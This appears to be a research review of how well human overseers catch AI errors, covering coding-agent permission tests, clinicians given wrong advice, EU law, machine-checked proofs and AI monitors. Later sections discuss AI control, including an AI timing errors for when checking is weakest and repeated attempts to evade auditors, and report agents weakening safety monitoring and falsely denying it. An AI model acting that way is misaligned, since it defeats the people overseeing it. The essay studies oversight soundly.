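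Some errors leave no sign that an explanation could reveal. In Short's two experiments, people decided whether to close a school using an automated snowfall forecast, sometimes with the raw data beside it. In one experiment, the forecasts were wrong because weather is unpredictable, and the raw data agreed with them. In the other, the algorithm had miscalculated, so the data contradicted the forecast and an attentive person could notice. An operator who checks the forecast against the data can catch a miscalculation before it does harm, but can discover an error caused by unpredictable weather only after the weather arrives.

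## Studies of people checking AI systems

An overseer is a person responsible for checking an AI system's outputs or actions. Many overseers are software developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands largely on their own. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors an overseer misses, so the clearest detection rates come from experiments in which researchers insert errors on purpose and count how many the overseers find.

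### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of these prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in a prompt, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

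Each tester was given one planted command, so the detection rate is for a first failure. Most automation experiments average first failures together with later ones. Testers only had to refuse the command and did not need to diagnose a problem or recover from it. Most of the misses were therefore probably failures of attention, although some testers may not have known what the command would do.

People might be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a product to support, and it used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). The company does not say how many safe commands the testers or the check refused, so the hit rates alone cannot show how well either distinguished safe commands from dangerous ones. In real use, people refuse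 about 3 percent of permission prompts. If the testers had refused safe commands at that rate, their *d′* would have been about 0.8, which is better than guessing but not by much.

The automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Adding their refusals to the check's would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of the check's, so the commands the check missed were also harder than average for people to catch. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might do better than one who had just approved 50 routine ones, but the experiment did not test that.

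### Approval habits in ordinary use

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this is not careless in itself. Users reject far more of the agent's plans, 39 percent, but they may do so simply because they wanted something different, which takes no skill at finding errors.

Users supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't stop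 for approval also gives its user more chances to interrupt. The usage records don't include the number of errors that either group missed.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 percent for connecting to the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Sixty-one percent of them often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

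Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who were not aware of one. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, and the difference remained. These figures are self-reports from volunteers, so they are limited evidence of how developers actually behave.

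### Shortcuts in reviewing code

The volume of code that agents produce makes close review difficult. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output with agents grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. If a careful reviewer could read 400 lines an hour, 10,000 lines would take 25 hours.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they cope. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. When reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

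- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done;
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd;
- trusting the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Each of these shortcuts saves time and usually works. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. With the last shortcut, people do the least checking in the areas they understand least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

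Developers also described losing touch with code they had not written. One wanted to change a font size and spent quite a while working out how the program was structured. An operator who has been out of the loop has a similar problem when taking over a plant. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at one large technology company, and most delegated fairly small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people supervise an agent that works for hours. They also do not include detection rates.

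Other developers share the concern. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way of adjusting how much freedom agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. An experiment by Balepur and colleagues, summarized in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, gives some support for the second worry. People did better on a first task with a coding agent but understood the code less. They lost most of this advantage when they had to extend the program without the agent.

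### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure how well experts perform when the AI they oversee is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists rated correctly.

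| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice about twice as often as the least experienced, which suggests that knowing the subject helps, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. Correct suggestions may also have raised accuracy, so the drop in accuracy from correct to wrong suggestions is probably larger than the harm wrong advice does compared with working alone. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI advice.

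People may defer to any confident adviser. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which physicians given inaccurate advice performed roughly 40 percent worse than those given accurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human colleague.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The physicians who gained most from the model therefore also had the least knowledge to check it. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

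Doctors in real clinics may be more independent than these experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a computer could barely tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

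### Hazards that the AI leaves out

Shin studied a kind of error in which a model leaves out a danger that it would have reported if asked a broader question. Unlike a wrong suggestion, an omission like this gives the overseer nothing to disagree with.

Shin tested four language models on 64 written radiology cases, giving each model three different instructions. Each case described a nodule, a small spot on the lung, and an unrelated emergency, such as trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the emergency.

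In the third result, the models were simply following instructions. The second is more worrying, because doctors routinely ask about one finding, and the models were not told to omit anything else. They could evidently recognize the emergencies, since they reported them when the question was open-ended.

People also fail to report things they are not looking for. In one experiment, 83 percent of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. A colleague who sees only an AI's report has a different problem. The report may describe the nodule accurately, so that checking every statement reveals no error, and yet read the same whether or not the patient had the emergency. The colleague's *d′* for the emergency would then be zero. To notice the omission, they would have to examine the scan themselves, which is the work the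 AI was supposed to save them.

Shin did not test whether human readers notice the omissions, so this last step is an inference. The cases came from templates, and newer models may do better. Across all seven models in the study, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one leading model reliably reported dangers whatever the task. The remedy is also fairly simple. In 24 scenarios, a second AI given an open-ended instruction to look for anything missing restored every omitted finding. Like a mass balance display, this check does not depend on predicting the particular hazard, although someone has to realize that the first report might be incomplete.

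### How often overseers see a failure

The better an AI performs, the less often its overseer sees it fail, and the experiments on complacency suggest that people will then check it less. Current models are already very accurate on simple questions, but they are less consistent than a single test indicates.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. For an overseer, one good answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model will handle a slightly different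 task correctly.

These error rates are presumably higher than those on routine work, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. An overseer who checks 50 answers a day would encounter an error on most days if 3 percent were wrong, but only about once in 20 working days if 1 in 1,000 were.

Failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Someone who has checked a model's text for months may therefore have little idea how well it will interpret photographs.

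An ordinary person can recognize these errors without special training, but busy people in the complacency experiments missed failed gauges that were also easy to recognize.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent makes people worse at overseeing it. In their account, the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can absorb them, so the overseer starts approving by habit, loses track of the system and gets less practice at the underlying task. This makes the overseer less able to judge the next action. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

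| Step in the argument | Evidence from people using AI | Evidence from older automation |
|---|---|---|
| People approve routine requests without reading them | Anthropic's planted command; the survey by Wu and colleagues | Complacency experiments |
| They replace review with shortcuts | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | Research on automation bias |
| They lose track of what the system is doing | Developers' own accounts | Out-of-the-loop experiments |
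| Their skill fades | Mixed, and mostly from colonoscopy | Studies of pilots |

The first two steps have direct support. The third relies mainly on experiments with operators of much simpler machines, and the evidence of lasting skill loss from AI is weak. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility of a feedback loop, in which developers train models on the judgments of people who are no longer checking properly.

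No study described here measures how well the same overseers detect errors before and after months of supervising agents, which would test the whole chain. The drop from 17 to 5 percent within a session is the closest evidence, but fatigue or habit could explain it, and both might disappear after a night's sleep. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some people get better at supervising, or at least more active. A randomized test like the one Gan and Gan propose, in which some developers supervise agents and others write code themselves, could settle the question.

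Incident records provide real cases, but not how often such failures happen. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 695 documented failures between people and AI agents. In some of them, supervision had lapsed while the system was still working as expected, which fits the argument.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add displays that help overseers catch up and to build in pauses at important moments. They want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognize fatigue and keep them in practice. Much of this resembles Bainbridge's advice to plant designers in 1983.

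### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring and some medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues describe this requirement as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

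Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for most high-risk systems were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organizations therefore need to check the amended timetable for their own system's date.

A duty of effective oversight requires more than having a person in place. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose approval the system needs before it can proceed from one who can interrupt a system that otherwise runs by itself. They argue that to meet the legal requirement for oversight, the person must actually be prepared and able to intervene. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were in the first role and had full power to refuse, but 86 percent of them let the dangerous command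 through. A person may also be unable to intervene at all. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's database in 2025, the founder found out only after the deletion was complete.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not require anyone to test overseers with seeded errors. A company could keep a complete log of human approvals without knowing whether its overseers would catch half of dangerous actions or one in twenty. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions that make it effective. For rare harms, a company might wait years for enough incidents to measure any reduction. Testing with seeded errors would produce results sooner, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

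## Whether the findings extend to superhuman AI

Most of the overseers in these studies were checking work that an expert could have done without the AI. Superhuman AI does a task better than the people who must check its work. The case for expecting its overseers to fail as operators have failed can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators who do not understand a system handle its new failures badly.
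2. People who oversee superhuman AI will not understand it.
3. Superhuman AI will sometimes fail in new ways.
4. Its overseers will therefore miss those failures.

Bainbridge made a large part of this argument in 1983, when she wrote that people cannot judge a computer if it was installed because its decisions are better than theirs. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) applied her argument to machine learning and called the result "the control problem." They divided it into four difficulties: people cannot follow the machine's reasoning, cannot keep their attention on it, come to trust it too much, and lose their own skills. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar case about AI agents, whether or not the agents are superhuman.

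Zerilli and colleagues, however, think complacency is most dangerous when a machine is usually right, and nearly harmless once it is almost perfect. For example, few drivers supervise their automatic gearbox or need to. Zerilli and colleagues therefore advise against using a decision tool for high-stakes work unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. If they are right, some superhuman AI may need almost no oversight.

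### Testing the premises

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that operators without understanding handle new failures badly. Understanding a simulated plant helped trainees with new faults that resembled practiced ones, but not with new categories of fault. Thirteen airline crews kept control after losing their airspeed readings, even though they did not fully diagnose the problem. Overseers who understand their system less well than the trainees understood the plant will probably be no better at identifying new kinds of failure. But the crews show that people can survive a failure they do not understand if they have a safe response to it.

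Overseers may still understand the work of a superhuman AI. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone, but its users know what multiplication is and can check an answer by dividing. Many mathematicians can follow proofs they could never have found. The premise that overseers will lack understanding is more plausible when a decision depends on thousands of considerations at once, or when the AI works too fast for anyone to study what it did.

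The claim that superhuman AI will sometimes fail in new ways is the safest of the three. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. Superhuman systems also make ordinary mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. The withdrawals came after someone found a sign error, meaning a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. Any mathematician would recognize such an error when shown the line it is on, but might need weeks to find that line.

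High reliability does not remove this concern for a superhuman AI as it does for a gearbox. A system that makes 10 million decisions a year, with one error in every 100,000, still makes 100 errors a year, and some of them may be far more harmful than a broken gearbox. Its record is also poor evidence of how it will behave in conditions that have never occurred, like the half-empty vessel in the chemical plant.

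The argument also draws a conclusion about detection, although most of the evidence on understanding concerns diagnosis and recovery. A person can notice that something is wrong without knowing what, as when a tank's inflow and outflow do not match. The conclusion that overseers will miss the failures therefore depends on a further assumption, that nothing except their own understanding would reveal them. That assumption is false for some kinds of work and nearly true for others.

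### What overseers have that operators lack

Gaube and colleagues count both handover, in which a person takes over from a failing system, and error detection, in which a person decides whether to accept what the system produced, as human oversight. Most research on pilots and plant operators concerns handover. The crew of Air France 447, for example, had less than five minutes to regain control of the aircraft. A mathematician checking an AI's proof is doing error detection. They can take a year without the delay causing an accident, and if the proof is bad, they only have to reject it, not recover a failing system.

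Employers decide whether overseers get this time. The experts who checked an AI's grading had about 15 seconds per answer, although the answers could have waited a week.

Overseers can also replay what the AI did. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident could not replay the operators' thinking and had to rely on their memories of it. If someone has saved an AI's inputs and settings, an overseer can run it again with one input changed and see whether the answer changes. Repeated runs expose errors that come and go, which current models still make on simple questions, but not errors that the AI makes every time. The overseer also cannot rerun the rest of the events, such as what happened to a patient or a power grid.

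Practice is also easier to arrange. Bainbridge advised against artificial failures in a plant, but an overseer's employer can insert errors into finished work and remove them before anyone uses it. Zerilli and colleagues thought such tests looked promising, but noted that they work by secretly making a reliable system less reliable. For reviews of AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest planting an inappropriate statistical test, a sign error, or training data that has leaked into the test set.

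The largest difference may be that people can verify some results without understanding them.

### Verifying a proof without following it

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications, so doubling *n* makes the work eight times as large. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that any method can get arbitrarily close to. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, so with the best methods, doubling *n* makes the work about 4.8 times as large. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

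The paper is 111 pages long, and its proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. The networks would end up smaller than a minimum size that the AI proved separately, so the faster method cannot exist.

An overseer does not have to follow any of this, because OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from a few axioms. The overseer still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should and decide whether to trust the checker.

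The statement is short. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it describes programs that may use constants, the input numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each operation counts as one unit, and the outputs must equal the matrix product exactly. The exponent is the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach. A graduate student could check these definitions against a textbook.

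People need to be careful about what the machine check covers:

| Result | Formalized in OpenAI's Lean proof? |
|---|---|
| The exponent is 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic), for programs without division | Yes |
| Related exact results for rectangular tables | Yes |
| The same exponent when programs may also divide | No |
| For every *n* of 2 or more, at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up | No |

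For square tables with 100 rows, the last result gives a minimum of 15,812 multiplications or divisions. Someone who read only that the theorem was "checked in Lean" might assume this number was checked too. The missing case of division matters less, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

People can test the checker by checking the same proof with another one. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the formal proof from 592 files with 257,771 lines. Two checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other, so their agreement is much better evidence than two runs of the same program.

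Even the best proof checker can accept a worthless theorem if the statement is badly written. Suppose a mistake in the definition of a valid program meant that no program could satisfy it. The claim that every valid program needs at least a million steps would then be true, and the checker would accept a proof of it, but only because there are no valid programs. Go Check Yourself formalized a related result about the size of circuits that detect repeated items in a list. It guarded against this problem by also constructing such a circuit, to show that the theorem was about something that exists.

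That related result shows what verification can miss. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. The part about testing lists implied that ordinary logic circuits for this task must grow faster than the list does, which researchers had been trying to show since the 1970s. OpenAI had not pointed this out. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers did not yet understand how the AI had arrived at the bound. The machine check established the theorem about matrices but did not reveal what else the paper implied. The unmentioned result was welcome in this case, but a report that leaves out a danger can pass the same kind of check.

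Understanding can also come later. In early October, OpenAI published the faster multiplication method, the half of the result that shows an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Within weeks, other mathematicians found their own proofs of it, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an account for other researchers, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) observes that machine-checked proofs, once too laborious for most research, now often accompany AI-generated solutions to open problems. Superhuman AI can therefore make its own work easier to check. But only 42 percent of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote about them, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An overseer with hundreds of results to accept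 may be tempted to skip this step, even though it is the one step that requires a person who knows the subject.

### What overseers lack

When the controller in the chemical plant fails, the operator can work the valve by hand. The temperature may vary by a degree or two, but the reaction stays safe. The overseer of a superhuman system has no fallback as good as the system, so rejecting its output always means relying on something less capable.

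Suppose people get 10 percent of tasks wrong, and an overseer who rejects an AI's answer has a person redo the task. The overseer rejects half of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. The figures below are for 1,000 tasks.

| | AI wrong on 20 tasks | AI wrong on 1 task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers the overseer accepts | 10 | 0.5 |
| Right answers the overseer rejects | 49 | 50 |
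| Errors people make when redoing rejected tasks | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Total errors with the overseer | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| Total errors without the overseer | 20 | 1 |

The overseer removes about a fifth of the weaker AI's errors but makes the stronger AI's results more than five times worse, mainly by replacing good answers with human ones. This quantifies Bainbridge's problem of which decisions to reject, and gives some support to Zerilli and colleagues' view that a sufficiently good machine is better left alone. The overseer is still worthwhile if the AI's rare errors do much more harm than ordinary human ones, or if rejecting an answer leads to a closer look instead of a worse answer. A safe response, like flooding the vessel, can be valuable even if it accomplishes nothing else.

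Operators can also get help from people who know how the machine works. Boeing's engineers could have explained MCAS to pilots in a few sentences because someone had written its rule. Developers of a learned system know how they trained it, but nobody wrote the rules it learned, so nobody can give overseers a full account of how it works. After Three Mile Island, engineers had months to think and wrote better procedures for the operators. Engineers can also study a learned system and run it as often as they like. They will learn how it behaves in the cases they try, but not necessarily why.

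Copies of one AI can all make the same error. If 100 doctors each have a 5 percent chance of overlooking a rare danger, and their errors are independent, about 95 of them will notice it and can warn the others. If 100 hospitals use copies of one system that always overlooks it, nobody gets a warning. Comparing the copies makes the problem worse because their agreement looks like confirmation. The airspeed probes on Air France 447 had a similar weakness and iced up together. The remedy is to use checks that don't share the same weaknesses, but Gan and Gan warn that this can be hard to arrange. For example, a human reviewer and a second AI may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

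The last disadvantage is that a failing AI can write reassuring explanations of its false outputs, whereas a broken thermometer only gives false readings. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said that one of the agents had then falsely denied it. An overseer who relies mainly on the system's own reports of its current state is therefore worse off than an operator with separate gauges. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping records that the AI cannot edit, although someone still has to read them.

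### Errors timed to interruptions

Ordinary faults occur whether or not the operator is paying attention, but Gan and Gan consider errors that arrive just when checking is weakest. Their example is AI control, a family of safety methods designed for the possibility that a capable AI may be working against its users. In one such method, a weaker but trusted model selects some of the capable AI's outputs for people to audit. Researchers studying these methods have assumed that auditing an attack always exposes it. Gan and Gan point out that this depends on the auditors' skill, which may have faded while the automatic checks were working well.

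In the simulation, the organization with the best checker misses few errors over the long run, but it misses most of the errors that occur when the checker first fails. An AI that could choose when to introduce errors would choose that moment, so the long-run average is a poor guide to the risk. Errors can also cluster at that point without any intent, because a software change may disable the checker and introduce bugs at the same time.

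A minimum standard that applies at all times avoids this weakness because it does not depend on how often the checker fails. But the standard would have to be high if a single successful attack could be disastrous. To catch 99 percent of attempts without the checker, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound work, people would need about six times the skill that the middle organization in the simulation keeps. Gan and Gan conclude that other measures, such as delaying the decision or suspending the service until the checker is back, would have to provide more of the protection.

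Repeated attempts can help either the AI or the auditors. If auditors catch half of all attempts, independently, an AI that tries five times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once and the same chance of being caught at least once. The auditors are therefore much more useful if the first detection leads someone to shut the system down and if the harm from a successful attempt is not immediate. Gan and Gan's standard also covers only the kinds of error it names, and an AI trying to get past the auditors could choose another kind.

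### A proof and a plan for a power grid

Suppose a superhuman AI draws up a 20-year plan for a country's power grid, deciding which power stations, lines and batteries to build and when. Operators need to understand the process, the automation and the current state of both. The plan differs from a proof in these three respects.

| What there is to understand | Machine-checked proof | Grid plan |
|---|---|---|
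| The process | What the statement means | How demand, weather, equipment and prices will behave for 20 years |
| The automation | The checker; the AI that wrote the proof can remain a mystery | Which goals and assumptions produced the plan |
| The current state | Which version of which statement has passed | What has been built, and what has changed since the forecast |

Parts of the plan are almost as easy to verify as a proof. For any hour, a separate program can confirm that supply matches demand and that no line carries more power than it safely can. Like a mass balance, this check works whatever caused the mistake.

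Defining a good plan is much harder. Suppose the government of a country with a million electricity customers asks for the cheapest plan in which customers lose power for no more than three hours a year on average. A plan that leaves 10,000 people in a remote valley without power for 200 hours each, and everyone else for one hour, gives an average of 2.99 hours. It meets the requirement, but hardly anyone would want it. An overseer who understands what the grid is for would object, but only after noticing the valley. The next plan may have a flaw that nobody thinks to look for, and it would still pass a formal check of the requirement.

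The plan also depends on future demand, which nobody can know today, not even a brilliant engineer with a proof checker. Suppose peak demand is now 10 gigawatts and the AI plans for 13.5. If demand grows by 1 percent a year, it will reach 12.2 gigawatts in 20 years and the country will have power to spare. If it grows by 2 percent a year, it will reach 14.9 and the country will be 1.4 gigawatts short.

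Overseers can still make the plan easier to check by carrying it out in stages. After five years, demand would be 10.5 gigawatts in the first case and 11.0 in the second, so planners could discover the forecasting error long before the shortage. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of oversight as a separate layer, in which people watch how a system performs over time and redesign or retrain it. People in another layer correct single outputs as they appear, and those in a third enforce regulations and contracts. For the grid, these three groups could be the planners, the control room operators and the regulator.

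Staged oversight works only for mistakes that show up gradually. If the plan fails in a once-in-30-years cold spell, there is about a 51 percent chance that none will occur during the plan's 20 years. People would then have two decades of good experience with a plan that had been dangerous all along. Meanwhile, the country's own planners might lose practice, and much of what the AI had them build would be too expensive to undo.

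The comparison with operators therefore fails for the proof, because the overseer is in no hurry, does not have to take over, and can check the proof without understanding the AI. The comparison holds fairly well for the grid plan, where people must judge a system by results that look normal until something suddenly goes wrong. Most AI work probably falls between the two. Software, for instance, can pass precise tests and still do something nobody wanted.

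### Whether AI monitors restore detection

If people cannot check a superhuman system, another AI might check it for them. The best evidence comes from direct comparisons. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, an automatic check did far better than people, and in Shin's radiology scenarios, a second AI restored what the first had left out. AI monitors can also read everything an agent does at any hour, so they avoid some of the weaknesses that make people poor monitors.

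Critics can reply that someone then has to oversee the monitor. Bainbridge raised this problem in 1983, when she asked who would notice that an alarm had stopped working. People stop checking a monitor that is nearly always right, and those who rely on it may lose the skill to work without it. A monitor as capable as the AI it watches may be no easier to understand, and a much weaker one may miss the same subtle errors that people miss.

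The chain of checkers does not have to continue forever, because the checking can get simpler at each level. For example, a proof that no one fully understands can go to a checker whose rules people do understand. People can also test a monitor instead of understanding it. Gan and Gan suggest regularly scoring the monitor alone on new cases with known answers, drawn from current work. The organization then learns if the monitor has become worse at telling good work from bad, even when the monitor has reported no fault.

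Such tests are limited when failures are rare or unexpected. A monitor that catches all of 300 planted errors could still miss about 1 percent of errors of that kind, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would require catching all of about 3,000 planted errors. AI can easily produce that many, but the test would still cover only the kinds of errors that a person or an AI had thought of.

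The hardest question is whether monitors miss different errors from the systems and people they work with. Suppose a monitor misses 11 of 100 dangerous actions. Adding an equally good but independent monitor would leave only about one undetected, whereas adding an identical copy would leave all 11. Anthropic's test is discouraging because people refused only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, fewer than half as many as they would have if the misses had been independent. If people and software miss so many of the same errors, two models trained on similar data may share even more.

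Researchers could test this on AI-generated mathematics, which contains errors that nobody planted. They could give mathematicians a set of AI-written proofs that no one has yet formalized, let half of the mathematicians use AI helpers, and ask everyone which proofs are wrong. Later attempts to formalize the proofs would reveal many of the answers, whereas a similar experiment on grid plans would take 20 years to score. If the mathematicians with helpers found more of the real errors without rejecting more of the sound proofs, the helpers would have restored some of their ability to detect errors. If the helpers missed the same errors as the mathematicians, people would still be relying on AI whose mistakes they couldn't detect.
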